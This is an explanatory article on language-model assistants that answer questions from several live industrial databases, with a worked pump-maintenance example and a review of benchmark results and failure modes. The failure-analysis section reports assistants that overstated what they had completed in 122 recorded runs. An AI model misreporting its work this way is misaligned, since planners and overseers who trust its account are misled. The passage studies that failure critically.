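# Language-Model Assistants That Answer Questions from Live Industrial Databases: Safety and Reliability

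## What is an assistant that answers questions from live plant data?

A plant-data assistant is a language model with software that lets it query an industrial site's databases and answer questions in ordinary language. A language model by itself produces text from patterns learned in training, so it has no record of which pump in a particular refinery raised an alarm last night. The software sends the model's requests to the site's databases and returns the results. A maintenance planner can type a question and read a reply, where previously they would open several programs, export a list from each and match the lists by hand.

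That matching takes up a good deal of engineers' time. Staff at the chemical company Dow called it a key challenge in Oil & Gas IQ's *Advancing Gen AI-Enabled Asset Reliability at Dow*, an interview about a pilot chatbot for the company's maintenance records, and said that critical entries in those records are often wrong or missing. The questions people want an assistant to answer vary a lot in difficulty. *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Löwenmark, Strömbergsson and colleagues, 2025) gives examples collected in workshops with industry experts. Some need only a search and a count, such as which faults were most common this month. Others, such as which bearing faults have worsened most since last week, need a judgement about the machine's condition.

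### Where a plant keeps its data

A large plant usually keeps its data in several systems, bought at different times for different departments. Each system is a separate source for the assistant. The rates of change below are typical, but they vary by site.

| Source | What it records | How fast it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Historian | Time-stamped sensor readings such as temperature, pressure and vibration, often with an alarm log | Every few seconds, or faster |
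| Manufacturing execution system (MES) | Which order is running on which machine, what came out, what went to scrap | With each production step |
| Maintenance system | The list of equipment, repair orders, service requests, past inspections | When staff open, update or close an order |
| Bill of materials | The parts that make up each product or machine | When engineers revise a design, often after months |
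| Stock and purchasing | Quantities on the shelf, orders with suppliers, expected deliveries | With each withdrawal, delivery or new order |

These systems differ enormously in speed. A gas turbine's controller typically runs through its control logic every few tens of milliseconds, while a bill of materials may go unchanged for a year. The controller figure comes from *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* by Fu and Gabriel (2026), who built part of an assistant for two gas power plants at the equipment maker GE Vernova.

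What an answer can mean also depends on how the plant turns readings into records. In the process plants that Löwenmark and colleagues studied, sensors send samples to a database on a schedule or when a reading looks abnormal. Analysts can't inspect every recording, so they set rules for each component, such as a vibration threshold, and the monitoring system raises an alarm when a reading breaks one. An analyst then looks at the signal and, if a significant fault has developed, writes a note and a work order. Löwenmark and colleagues put the share of informative alarms below 20%, so an alarm in the log proves that a reading broke a rule but is much weaker evidence that a component such as a bearing is failing.

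### One question, four sources

Suppose a planner at a plant asks, "Which pumps in unit 2 had a vibration alarm in the last 30 days, have no open repair order, and have a spare bearing in stock?" The plant and its figures are fictional, but the question is ordinary. The planner wants to know which suspect pumps a crew could repair now without duplicating work already under way.

The equipment list in the maintenance system shows which pumps are in unit 2. The historian, which at this plant also holds the alarm log, has vibration alarms for fourteen of them in the last 30 days. The maintenance system has open repair orders for six of the fourteen, leaving eight without one. For the last clause, the stock database counts bearings by part number, not by pump, so the assistant first looks up the part number of each pump's bearing in the bill of materials. Five of the eight pumps have a matching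 bearing in stock.

So the correct answer is five pumps. A pump counts if at least one bearing that fits it is on the shelf, even if another pump takes the same type and only one is left. A planner who wanted to repair all five on the same day would need to ask a slightly different question. This is a multi-source question, meaning one that can't be answered without combining data from two or more sources.

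### How the question becomes an answer

The assistant works in a loop. The software around the model, called the harness, first sends it the question and a list of tools. Each tool has a name, a description in ordinary language and a list of the values it needs. The model chooses between tools largely by reading their descriptions. *Intelligent Assistants for the Semiconductor Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Planning Agents* (Dobrovsky, Schekotihin and Burmer, 2025) describes a proof of concept built for the chipmaker Infineon, in which the description of the main database tool begins "Useful if you need to retrieve information about failure analysis jobs".

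The model then writes a tool call, a structured request that names one tool and fills in its values. For the pump question, it might start with a tool named `list_equipment` and the values "unit 2" and "pump". The harness, not the model, runs the request against the maintenance system, under the access rights the site has set. It returns a text list of identifiers, the codes that system uses for its pumps, and adds the list to the model's input. The model then writes either another call or the answer.

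A sensible run on the pump question takes five calls, which look up equipment, alarms, repair orders, bearing types and stock. The model also has to combine the resulting lists. It can read them and remove the six pumps that have open orders itself, or it can put the result of one call into the next so that the database does the filtering.

The loop usually ends when the model judges that it has gathered enough. Dobrovsky and colleagues built one version that works this way, with configurable limits on time and the number of rounds, and another that drafts a plan, revises it after each step and stops after at most fifteen steps. If the database rejects a query for faulty syntax, their harness returns the error message to the model for up to two more attempts. A well-formed query with the wrong date does not trigger this repair. The harness also trims the accumulated text to half of the model's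 context window, the amount it can read at once. In a long run, this can remove early results that the final answer needs. The models tested, Mixtral and Llama 3, had far smaller windows than those of 2026, but a month of readings from a historian can still exceed a large window.

### Ways of reaching the data

Tools handle the model's request differently from site to site. In text-to-SQL, the model writes the database query itself in SQL, the standard language for querying tables. *From SQL Generation to Tool Selection* (2026) describes the simplest form, in which the model gets a description of the database's tables and a single tool that accepts any query. This setup takes little preparation and can handle questions nobody foresaw, but the model has to work out which tables and columns hold the answer and how they relate.

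With approved functions, people write and review the queries beforehand, and the model can only choose one and fill in the values. Fu and Gabriel's software, for example, offers eight operations on a map of the plant's control logic, such as tracing which signals feed into a given block. Simple rules match the question to an operation, and the model does the matching where the rules fail. If no operation matches, the assistant declines to answer. Otherwise, fixed code looks up the names and runs the query, and the model explains the result in prose. The model cannot change the retrieved data, which the user sees beside the explanation, but the explanation can still contain errors.

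Document retrieval suits manuals, reports and free-text notes. In retrieval-augmented generation, the software searches for passages that resemble the question and adds them to the model's input. *SuSi-RAG* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), from the engineering company Bosch, refines this method for machine faults. A model extracts the station, symptom, component and error code from a technician's question, and the software compares them with the same fields in past maintenance records. Such searches are a poor basis for a count because they return only the best matches, and other relevant records may never reach the model.

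The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is an open standard for connecting models to any of these kinds of tools. Before that, as *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol* (2026) explains, developers wrote a separate integration for each pairing of an AI application with an outside system. Connecting three assistants to five sources would have taken fifteen integrations. Under MCP, each source gets one server, a program that lists the available tools and runs the calls, and each assistant contains a client that can connect to any server. The client requests the list of tools while the assistant is running, so, as *Beyond Formal Semantics for Capabilities and Skills* (2025) notes about manufacturing, nobody has to train the model on a particular plant's functions. MCP standardizes only the form of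 the exchange. A server can offer unrestricted SQL or a handful of approved functions, and that choice affects reliability far more than the protocol does.

### What "live" means, and what an answer needs

An assistant uses live data when it queries the sources as someone asks a question, instead of relying on the model's training or a file exported last month. Live data can still lag behind the plant. If a storekeeper takes the last bearing at 9:40 but doesn't log it until after lunch, a query at 10:00 will return one bearing, and the assistant will wrongly report that one is in stock.

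A good answer must be true, complete, current and traceable, and it can fail on any one of these while meeting the others. It is true if every pump it lists meets the conditions. It is complete if it lists every pump that does. If it names only four of the five, everything it states is true, but the reader can't tell that a pump is missing. It is current if the data still describe the plant when the planner reads them. Last night's stock count, for example, may be out of date. It is traceable if the planner can see the source, query and time behind each statement, a record engineers call provenance. Without provenance, the planner can check even a correct answer only by repeating the whole search.

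Companies draw up their own versions of this list. Zhang and colleagues required accuracy, links to source documents, continuous updates and speed over a large body of records. They did not list completeness separately, and they seem to count an incomplete answer as inaccurate. That is reasonable for a troubleshooting guide. But when a question asks for every item that meets a condition, grouping the two obscures omissions, which are the errors a reader is least able to spot.

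People also tend to treat traceability as a substitute for the other properties. Nicolai Gruber, a consultant who works on AI at Mercedes-Benz, told the trade magazine Automotive Manufacturing Solutions that answers from one of the carmaker's systems can be trusted because they are "transparent, observable, and always linked to source data" (*Mercedes-Benz redefines connected manufacturing with AI, data and MO360*). A link lets a reader check what an answer includes, but it doesn't help the reader find a pump that the answer left out, because there is no statement to attach a link to.

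### Reading data and operating machines

These assistants read plant data and inform people, but they do not open valves or stop motors. *Retrieval-based and Fine-tuned LLM Approaches for Industrial Asset Health Monitoring* (2026) notes that language models in control rooms currently work best as a backup assistant rather than running the plant directly. Predictive warning systems also inform people, but without being asked. Control Global's *Honeywell AI pilot aids coker unit operations at TotalEnergies refinery* (2026) reports that a Honeywell system at TotalEnergies' refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, predicts dips in steam pressure 10 to 18 minutes earlier than before and alerts the operators.

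Some products are starting to let users edit records through an assistant, a step between reading data and operating the plant. The assistant in Maximo, a widely used maintenance system, answers requests such as "Show me all open work orders" and shows users only data they already have permission to see. According to IBM's *Using the AI assistant*, it cannot create or edit data. For version 9.2, however, IBM advertises an MCP server through which users can create a work order or change the status of an existing one by typing a command. An assistant that can edit records can save its errors to the database, where later queries will return them as fact.

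### Assistants in use

Mercedes-Benz announced in March 2025 that its Digital Factory Chatbot Ecosystem gives employees access to production databases. Staff can ask about machine maintenance or the best method for a manufacturing process and get "precise answers in several languages" (Mercedes-Benz, *AI and humanoid robots*, 2025). A separate self-service tool, built on the data company Databricks' Genie, is a closer match to the pump question. Chantal Schöpke, who manages the platform, showed Automotive Manufacturing Solutions how employees ask in plain language about quality, shop-floor, engineering or supply-chain data and receive tables and charts, along with the SQL code if they want it. During the demonstration, Schöpke and a colleague at the plant in Kecskemét, Hungary, worked through a paint problem. Neither account gives an accuracy rate for the answers.

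Bosch's maintenance assistant ran for over eight months on one active production line and handled 10,664 question-and-answer interactions. A typical user asks what to try next when a station keeps producing faulty welds even after the electrodes are replaced. The experts' reference answer starts with the welding position, moves on to the shuttle and the grippers, and ends with a check of the sensor signals. Zhang and colleagues designed the assistant to draw on records of past incidents, with a process for adding new ones, so its answers can be no more recent than the latest recorded incident.

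The GE Vernova software is live in a similarly limited sense. It reads a control-logic map built from an engineering export. The map can show every condition that could have shut a turbine down, but an engineer still needs measurements from the time of the shutdown to find out which of them did.

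## How often do these assistants answer correctly?

Headline scores in published tests range from 27% to over 99%. The tests differ too much in their questions, and in what they count as a correct answer, to compare the scores directly. On the broadest test, the best models of 2025 completed about two-thirds of the tasks. Systems that answer one kind of question from one database have scored far higher.

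### What AssetOpsBench contains

The broadest test is AssetOpsBench, which IBM researchers built around the cooling equipment of a real data center. They worked with reliability engineers for 18 months to write its 141 tasks (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). The data cover four chillers, which cool water for the building's air conditioning, and two air-handling units. They include 2.3 million sensor readings, 53 records of how such machines fail, and about 4,200 work orders from 11 years of maintenance.

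All of this takes place in a simulated environment, so the data don't change while an assistant works, as they would in a real plant. But the team deliberately kept the gaps and flat stretches in the sensor readings, and the work orders that technicians had logged late, so the data have many of the flaws of real plant data.

The tasks vary a lot. In one of the easiest, the assistant has to name some sensors on a wind turbine. A harder one requires a model that monitors a chiller's power use and raises an alert when it predicts that the use will exceed a limit. In at least one task, the right response is that the data don't allow a forecast. The tasks are worded the way operators talk, so the assistant has to work out, for example, that "energy consumption" means the sensor named "power input".

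Four specialist agents do the work. Each is a language model with its own tools for one kind of data:

- The sensor agent lists sites, machines and sensors, and fetches readings for a given period.
- The failure agent matches the ways a machine can fail with the sensors that would reveal each failure.
- The time-series agent forecasts readings and looks for abnormal ones.
- The work-order agent searches the maintenance history by writing and running its own Python code.

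Of the 141 tasks, 99 need only one specialist and 42 need several.

### Choosing each step, or planning them all first

Patel and colleagues compared two ways of coordinating the specialists. In the first, which they call Agent-As-Tool, a supervising model calls one specialist, reads the reply and decides what to do next. An ordinary assistant runs the same loop with its database tools.

In the second, Plan-Execute, a model writes the whole plan before any data come back. Another model reviews the plan for missing or unnecessary steps. Software then runs the steps in order, passing results from one to the next, and a final model writes the answer.

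If a user asks which sensor on Chiller 6 would best reveal an overheating compressor, a sensible plan is for the sensor agent to list the chiller's sensors and the failure agent to choose among them. Either design can do this if the first step works. But if the first step returns an empty list because the site name was slightly wrong, a supervisor that sees the empty list can try another name, whereas under a fixed plan the failure agent receives the empty list.

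GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, completed 65% of tasks when it chose each step after seeing the last result, and 38% when it planned everything first. The best plan-first score for any model was 46%, and no model passed 70% under either design. Patel and colleagues attribute the lower plan-first scores to errors that cascade from one step to the next. On tasks that needed several specialists, planning first cut GPT-4.1's steps from about six to three, but the average time fell only from 218 seconds to 180.

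Planning ahead may not always be worse, since Patel and colleagues tested only one version of each design and the size of the loss depended on the model. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell from 59% to 46%, about half of GPT-4.1's drop. Llama 4 Maverick completed only 27% of the tasks in a third arrangement, which gave it every tool at once and used no specialists. For that model, dividing the work among specialists made a bigger difference than the choice between the two designs.

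### What the 65% measures

These scores came from an LLM judge, a language model that grades other models' work. The judge, Llama 4 Maverick, agreed substantially with human experts on a sample of tasks. For each run, it compared the assistant's reasoning and final response with a written description of a good response. It judged whether the assistant had carried out all the required actions, whether it had used the right machine, sensor and period, and whether the result matched the expected one. The 65% is the score for the first criterion, task completion.

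GPT-4.1 scored 77% on retrieving the right data. In at least 12% of tasks, it had the right data but didn't finish, so better database access alone wouldn't have fixed those failures.

The test is also fairly small, with 141 tasks, so a score of 65% has a margin of error of roughly eight points either way. A gap of two or three points between models is therefore weak evidence that one is better. The gap between 65% and 38% is far too large to be explained by this margin.

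### How the runs failed

Patel and colleagues also examined about 881 recorded runs of the step-by-step design, using an automated procedure that could give each run up to two new failure labels beyond an existing list of 14. The largest new group, with 160 cases, was ineffective error recovery, in which the assistant failed to fix something that had gone wrong. The assistant overstated what it had completed in 122 cases and gave superfluous or ambiguous output in 110.

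If each of the 122 cases of overstatement comes from a different run, overstatement affects about 14% of the 881 runs. The paper prints 23.8% beside the 122 cases, but this can't be a share of all runs. Overstatement is the more dangerous of the two main failures, because a reader who sees an error message knows to look elsewhere. In the pump example, if the stock query fails after the assistant has found eight pumps without an open repair order, an assistant that overstates its work might report that all eight have a spare bearing. The planner would have no reason to doubt it.

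Some of the errors came from failed tool calls or crashed code. The failed calls were concentrated in a few tools, including one that reads data files, and often involved invented or badly formed input values. Steps in which an agent wrote its own code crashed more often than calls to ready-made functions.

That may help explain why two of the smaller models did well on most single-source tasks but failed almost completely on work orders, which was the worst result in the study.

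| Kind of task | Granite 3.3 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | 15 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Failure modes | 18 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| Time series | 19 of 23 | 20 of 23 |
| Work orders | 2 of 36 | 7 of 36 |

Patel and colleagues conclude that procedural work with many steps remains hard for small models. This is plausible, but the work-order agent was the only one of the four that had to write code, so the test can't separate the difficulty of the questions from the difficulty of writing code. A site that wanted to use a small model could try giving it ready-made work-order functions before concluding that it can't do the work.

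In about 10% of runs, an agent failed to ask for clarification when it needed to. To fix this, the team let the specialists question the supervisor at any point and reran the whole benchmark with Llama 4 Maverick. Its completion rate rose from 59% to 66%, or about ten more tasks, which put it just above GPT-4.1. But GPT-4.1 didn't have the same feature, and Llama 4 Maverick graded its own runs, so its improvement is more informative than its new ranking.

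Worked examples in the model's instructions mattered even more. On 65 tasks that excluded work orders and anything needing several specialists, removing the examples lowered GPT-4.1's average score from 80% to 33% and Granite's from 60% to 3%. Adding ten irrelevant specialists to the supervisor's list changed the scores only a little, and some models improved.

### The same approach on other equipment

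The IBM team tried the step-by-step design on 162 further tasks, which it has not released. The results varied widely. The design completed four of 15 tasks (26.7%) about faults in a metro train's compressor. On 42 tasks that drew on industrial work orders, from a system already in production, the results were nearly perfect, and a domain expert judged more than 90% of the responses correct.

Patel and colleagues don't fully explain the gap. The kind of data can't be the whole reason, since the small models did poorly on work orders in the main test, but work orders were the strong point here. More likely, the production system's tools and instructions had been fitted to its users' questions, while the compressor data were new to the agents. The two sets of tasks also differ in difficulty, and four out of 15 is a very rough estimate. Still, a buyer who saw only the production result would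 be badly misled about how the same design might do on unfamiliar machines.

### Three narrower systems

Three other systems have higher headline scores. *Chat with MES* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests an assistant for a simulated clothing factory. *LLM-Based Intelligent Data Extraction System for Industrial Equipment* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests one that answers questions about heat exchangers, which transfer heat between two fluids. *CausalPulse* (Shyalika, Jaimini and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that looks for the causes of production faults at Bosch.

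| Study | Data | Main model | What counts as success | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | Sensor readings, failure records and work orders, 141 tasks | GPT-4.1 | The assistant carries out every required action | 65% |
| Yuan and colleagues | One simulated factory database, 55 requests | GPT-4o | The right operations and a coherent reply | 80% |
| Chen and colleagues | One database for ten heat exchangers, 300 questions | GPT-4o, or a small local model | The assistant extracts the requested data correctly | Over 99%, or 92–96% |
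| Shyalika and colleagues | Measurements from one grinding process | Llama 3.1 8B, for planning | The assistant follows the expected steps | 98.7% |

**Chat with MES** tests an assistant on a clothing factory's database with 16 tables but only 312 records, which GPT-4 generated. The 55 requests, from imagined workers and managers, include changes to the records as well as questions. The assistant first replaces loosely worded names with those in the database. It then splits the request into steps, each a database query, a call to a ready-made function or a piece of reasoning.

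This assistant handled 44 of 55 requests correctly (80%). The same model, GPT-4o, handled 60% correctly when it had to write a single database query for each request. In one example, a manager asked how much of each raw material went into the orders for June 2024. The single query contained mistakes and returned nothing, which a user could easily have read as "no materials used". The step-by-step version found the orders, looked up the parts of each product and added up the materials.

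Of the 11 requests that still failed, seven involved a wrong chain of reasoning, three other errors such as faulty arithmetic, and one faulty syntax. Most of these errors, like a wrong date in a well-formed query, would not trigger an error message.

The 80% figure may also be a little too high. Yuan and colleagues wrote the reference answers by correcting the assistant's own output by hand, and GPT-4o then judged whether each new response was close enough to the reference. The researchers themselves say the system is still far from ready for a real factory.

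Chen and colleagues tested a heat-exchanger assistant using six months of real operating data from ten heat exchangers, copied into a single database. They wrote 300 questions, divided equally among three types. Simple questions ask for one value, such as an average temperature in January. Parallel questions ask for several unrelated values. Nested questions need one result to find the next, such as how many days a unit's heat transfer was above its average for the month.

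With GPT-4o running in the cloud, accuracy was above 99% for all three types. A much smaller model, run on a local workstation for plants that can't send data outside, scored between 92% and 96%. Its errors included column names that don't exist. The harness returned database errors to the model so it could try again, which fixed many but not all of these mistakes.

The high scores depended heavily on the instructions. Without worked examples, accuracy on nested questions fell to 0%, even with GPT-4o. Chen and colleagues ran the small model through LangChain, a popular general-purpose toolkit. The model answered none of the questions correctly with LangChain's standard instructions, and no more than 50% with the researchers' own instructions.

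Bosch is introducing **CausalPulse** at its oxygen-sensor plant in Anderson, South Carolina. A faulty grind can ruin a sensor, and scrap on this process costs about $15 million a year. When a measurement is abnormal, the assistant prepares the data, checks for anomalies, works out which variables could have influenced which others, and ranks the likely causes.

The 98.7% is the share of test queries in which the assistant planned the right steps, called the right tools, reused earlier results where it should have and coordinated its agents properly. Shyalika and colleagues separately measured how often it found the right cause of a fault, by marking which variables had changed at the time of each fault. The top-ranked cause was one of these in 44% of cases, and at least one true cause was among the top two in 65%. On average, 46% of the causes it named were right, and it found 40% of the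 true ones.

For one fault with three true causes, the system named two candidates, and one was right. Such a list can still help an engineer who uses it as a starting point. But the first cause listed is wrong more than half the time, so "98.7%" doesn't mean that the diagnosis is almost certainly correct. In this system, a conventional causal-analysis program ranks the causes, so a better language model wouldn't necessarily improve the ranking.

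### Why narrow systems score higher

Part of the explanation is that the heat-exchanger assistant has fewer ways to go wrong. It works with one database, ten similar machines and a short list of measurements. It never has to match a pump in one system to a part number in another, or choose whether to send a question to the sensor archive or the maintenance records. The AssetOpsBench supervisor has to make that choice in every task.

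Developers of a narrow system can also show the model examples of nearly every kind of question it will get. Accuracy dropped sharply when Patel and colleagues removed the examples, and also when Chen and colleagues did, which suggests that the examples account for much of these systems' success. Covering nearly every kind of question is harder when users can ask anything about the plant.

The definitions of success also differ. Extracting a correct average is easier than completing a forecast, and following the right procedure is not the same as finding the right cause. Bosch's system scored 98.7%, but it would score 44%, the lowest in the table, if only its first-ranked cause counted.

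Finally, the developers of the three narrow systems wrote or chose their own test questions. A competition based on AssetOpsBench suggests how much familiarity with the questions can matter. Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026), in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge*, analyzed entries that all used the same model, Llama 3 70B. Teams could submit repeatedly against 11 public tasks, and the organizers then ran the best entries on 11 hidden tasks about other types of equipment. In the part of the contest where teams improved the planning, the average score fell from 54% to 43%. In the part where they improved how the system carried out a plan, the average barely changed, but teams' public scores did not predict their hidden ones. The public leader went from eight out of 11 on the public tasks to five out of 11 on the hidden ones.

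The narrow systems can still suit a plant whose staff mostly ask for averages and trends from one database, and the heat-exchanger result is more relevant there. For a planner who asks open-ended questions across maintenance, stock and sensor data, 65% is a better starting estimate for models of that generation.

### What about the models of late 2026?

The strongest models of late 2026 appear to have no published task-completion scores on AssetOpsBench. In July 2026, IBM's AssetOpsBench repository still listed results for seven models and marked the leaderboard as due for an update with the latest models. In *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations*, Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026) raised GPT-4's score from 65% to 82% by reorganizing the data as a knowledge graph, a database of things and the typed relations between them. The newest model they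 tested was GPT-4.1.

Patel and colleagues ran GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025, only to compare their plans with reference plans. GPT-5 ranked ninth out of 11 models. The ranking is weak evidence of whether its answers would be right, because the measure scores how closely a plan matches the reference in wording and meaning. In another comparison of this kind, GPT-4.1 completed the most tasks even though its reasoning overlapped least with the reference text.

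Later studies mostly use smaller models and fewer tasks. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) brings together 14 projects that build on the benchmark. In one, Google's Gemma 4 26B was allowed to reason at greater length on 40 tasks that needed several specialists. The rate of made-up content fell from 12% to 5%, but the model was no better at retrieving the right data. In another, Llama 4 Maverick reached about 90% on ten tasks when it could search for background knowledge in several rounds, compared with 50–68% after a single search. The extra rounds raised the time per answer from at most 20 seconds to about two minutes. Ten tasks are too few to compare these results with those from the full benchmark.

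The closest evidence on newer models comes from office and IT systems. EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA tests assistants on multi-step work in areas such as human resources and customer service. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, counts a task as a success only if the databases end up in the correct state. On its leaderboard, which also covers OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ranks first with 51.1%, and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scores 50.4%.

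Diagnosing faults in IT systems is no easier. Claude Opus 4.7 ranks first on ITBench-AA with a score of 47%, according to Hugging Face. A model loses points on this benchmark if it names the true cause but adds other suspected causes. This is stricter than Bosch's check, which looks for a true cause somewhere near the top of the list.

These scores don't predict how well an assistant will do in a factory. The office tasks require changes to records, so an assistant that only reads plant data may well score higher, but missing sensor readings and inconsistent equipment names could lower its score. Still, the office results make it unwise to assume that newer models have solved the problem. A plant that wants a current figure will have to test the assistant on the plant's own questions.

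## Why are questions that need several sources harder?

To answer a multi-source question, an assistant has to find every source it needs, match the same item across them, run the queries in a workable order, pass results from one query to the next, and combine the results. An error in any of these tasks can make the answer wrong. In the most demanding recent test, the best assistant found exactly the right databases for about 60% of requests, but no assistant completed more than 17% of them.

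### Five tasks in one question

The planner's question about pumps in unit 2 involves all five tasks. Fourteen pumps have an alarm, eight of them have no open repair order, and the correct answer is the five of those eight with a bearing in stock. Each row below shows what happens if the assistant makes one error and does everything else correctly.

| Task | One possible error | Answer the planner gets |
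|---|---|---|
| Find every source | The assistant misses the stock database and assumes that any bearing in the bill of materials is available | Eight pumps, three of them without a spare |
| Match the same item | It fails to recognize one pump in the repair orders, where the pump has a different identifier | Up to six pumps, one already under repair |
| Run queries in order | It searches the stock database for pump identifiers before looking up the bearings' part numbers | No pumps |
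| Pass results on | It copies only seven of the eight pump identifiers into the bearing lookup | Four or five pumps |
| Combine the results | It keeps the six pumps that have open orders and drops the eight that don't | Up to six pumps, all already under repair |

In all five cases, every query can run without an error message. A failed match is especially awkward because it can wrongly remove items from the answer or add them. If the assistant can't connect a pump to its bearing, it leaves the pump off the list. If it can't connect a pump to its open repair order, it wrongly includes the pump, because the planner asked for pumps with no order.

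Within a single database, one query can link two tables through a shared identifier, and the database software returns only the rows that match. A historian and a stock system from different vendors usually have no such link, so the assistant has to build it.

### From the right databases to a finished task

Most text-to-SQL tests start with the right database already chosen. In *DSABench* (Luo, Wu and Xu, 2026), a test from October, the assistant must choose. For each task, it gets a request and a catalog of 11 to 166 databases, which it can search and inspect. Of the 815 tasks, 618 require using several databases together.

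One request is for the type of vocals in a song that has the same title as a film. The request describes the film only by its rental price, 0.99, and its stock, fewer than three copies. A film database holds the title, *Badlands*, and a music database holds the type of vocals. The assistant has to find both databases, query the film database first, and use the title in the second query. If it skips the first query, it has no title to search for in the music database.

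Success fell sharply as Luo and colleagues required more of the work to be right.

| What had to be right | Tasks that passed |
|---|---|
| Exactly the right databases, with none missing and none extra | 60.55% (best score) |
| The databases and the structure of the workflow | 34.66% (best score) |
| The databases, the structure and the result of every query | 6.69–7.98% (medians for four models) |
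| The same, with one clarifying question allowed | 11.44–13.25% (medians for four models) |

The first two rows show the best results from seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The last two rows show medians across 12 setups for each of four models, so part of the drop comes from comparing a best score with a median. The best setup completed 11.53% of tasks without a clarifying question and 16.99% with one.

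A single setup shows the losses more fairly. Claude Opus 5 chose the right databases for 482.5 of 815 tasks (each ambiguous task counts as two halves). It also got the structure right for 282 of those tasks, and every query right for 94.

The grading accounts for some of the difficulty. To get the structure right, an assistant also has to label the type of task correctly, for example as "parallel" or "exploratory", which wouldn't matter to a planner. But the label isn't the main problem, because the four models completed only 13–19% of tasks from the two largest collections in the test even when Luo and colleagues ignored the structure and checked only the query results.

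Some requests also left out conditions that the reference queries contained, such as a restriction to users eligible for a trial. In a separate experiment, the models received the exact question for each database, including any missing conditions, but average success was still only 11–14%. The test doesn't grade the final written answer, so an assistant could complete the workflow and then misreport the result.

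The way an assistant searched for databases mattered more than the choice of model. When the software showed the model up to three candidate databases and then required it to choose, the average score for choosing the right set was 22%. The score rose to 54% when the model could search for up to 30 rounds and was told to break the request into parts and find evidence for each. The second method used far more computation, so the comparison doesn't show which is better with the same amount of computation.

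Models rarely failed because they put queries in the wrong order. On tasks like the film and song request, models that found the right databases also chose a correct order at least 87.5% of the time. But they completed only 4–9% of these tasks, and giving them the correct order didn't help. The test included only 22 such tasks, so this is weak evidence about longer chains of queries.

### What one clarifying question can do

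In 105 of the tasks, the right database depends on what the user meant. For example, one request is "How many courses are offered by the department?" The answer is in one database if the user means the physics department and in another if the user means computer information systems.

The four models chose the right database in 18–20% of these cases without asking a question and in 58–61% with one question. The reply led a model to abandon a correct choice in less than 3% of the cases in which it asked. A simulated user supplied the replies, and each request had only two possible meanings, so results may be worse in real conversations.

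A plant can have the same ambiguity. If a company runs two sites that each have a unit 2, an assistant that guesses which one the user means may return an accurate list of pumps for the wrong site.

### Why finding most of the sources is not enough

One missing source is enough to make an answer wrong, so an assistant can find most of the sources for most questions and still fail often. Luo and colleagues measured this in the search tool that supplies candidate databases to the assistant. On parallel tasks, in which no query depends on the result of another, the tool's shortlist of ten contained 83.77% of the required databases on average, but it contained all of them for only 60.98% of the tasks.

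If a task needs three sources and a search finds each one with a probability of 0.84, independently of the others, the chance that it finds all three is 0.84 × 0.84 × 0.84, or about 0.59. This is close to the measured 61%, but it is only an illustration, because parallel tasks don't all need three databases, and a search that finds one of them may be more likely to find the others.

The more sources a task needs, the wider the gap becomes.

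| Databases in the reference answer | Average share on the shortlist | Tasks with all of them on the shortlist |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| 2–3 | 77.1% | 63.0% |
| 4–5 | 79.8% | 40.8% |
| 6 or more | 61.5% | 3.9% |

The figures in the row for two or three databases are lower because they include the ambiguous tasks, for which the tool had to find both possible databases even though the user needed only one. In the last row, a shortlist of ten leaves little room for wrong candidates. When the list had 50 places, it contained every required database for 57% of those tasks. The table covers only a single search, and an assistant that searches again may find databases it missed the first time.

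The risk of error also builds up across the later steps. The pump question takes five calls. If each call were right 95% of the time, independently of the others, all five would be right only about 77% of the time. For all five to be right 95% of the time, each call would have to be right about 99% of the time.

Real errors are correlated. A pump with an unusual identifier, for example, may fail to match in three systems at once. The errors then fall in fewer answers, so more answers are fully correct than multiplying the accuracy rates for each source would suggest. An assistant may also detect an empty result and try again, but it has much less reason to recheck a list of seven pumps that should have contained eight.

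Because every step has to be right, improving one step can leave the final success rate almost unchanged. In one experiment, Luo and colleagues had the model write a separate request for each database instead of sending the user's whole request to all of them. The average share of individual queries with correct results rose from 8–12% to 16–22%, but the share of tasks completed rose only from 6.7–7.5% to 6.9–9.7%. Presumably, many of the newly correct queries belonged to tasks in which another step was still wrong.

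### When the assistant already has the right databases

For *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?*, Ma, Shankar and colleagues (2026) first interviewed six companies that were building assistants for their own data. The companies work in technology, finance, food services, e-commerce, online software and health care. One makes project-management software and keeps its customer accounts, support tickets, sales contacts and invoices in separate systems. Its staff might ask which customers on a certain plan raised a support ticket in the last 30 days, which has much the same form as the pump question.

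The researchers used what they learned to build the Data Agent Benchmark, which has 104 questions on 17 datasets across four database systems. Every question requires at least two databases. Because company data are confidential, the researchers used public data and deliberately made most of it messier.

In 73% of the questions, the identifiers that link the databases don't match as written. A book might be `bid_123` in one database and `bref_123` in another, which is easy to fix once the assistant notices that the number is the same. Other mismatches are much harder to fix. In data on US government contracts, the team swapped similar characters, such as the digit 0 and the letter O, as a poor scan might. They did this separately in each database, so no simple rule restores the match. A plant can have the same problem when one sensor has three names in three systems.

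Each assistant attempted every question five times. The best one, built on GPT-5.5, answered correctly in 57% of attempts, compared with 52% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 48% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.5 got at least one of the five attempts right for 70% of questions, but a planner who received five different answers wouldn't know which to trust.

The grading was lenient in that an answer passed if it contained everything in the correct answer, even if it also contained errors. On the pump question, an assistant that listed all fourteen pumps with alarms would pass, because the five correct ones are among them, while one that listed only four of the five would fail. The 57% is therefore a much better measure of whether answers were complete than of whether they were free of errors.

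### What went wrong in the failed answers

Ma and colleagues also used GPT-5 to sort 196 failed runs into error types that the researchers had defined. Two types made up about 90% of the wrong answers.

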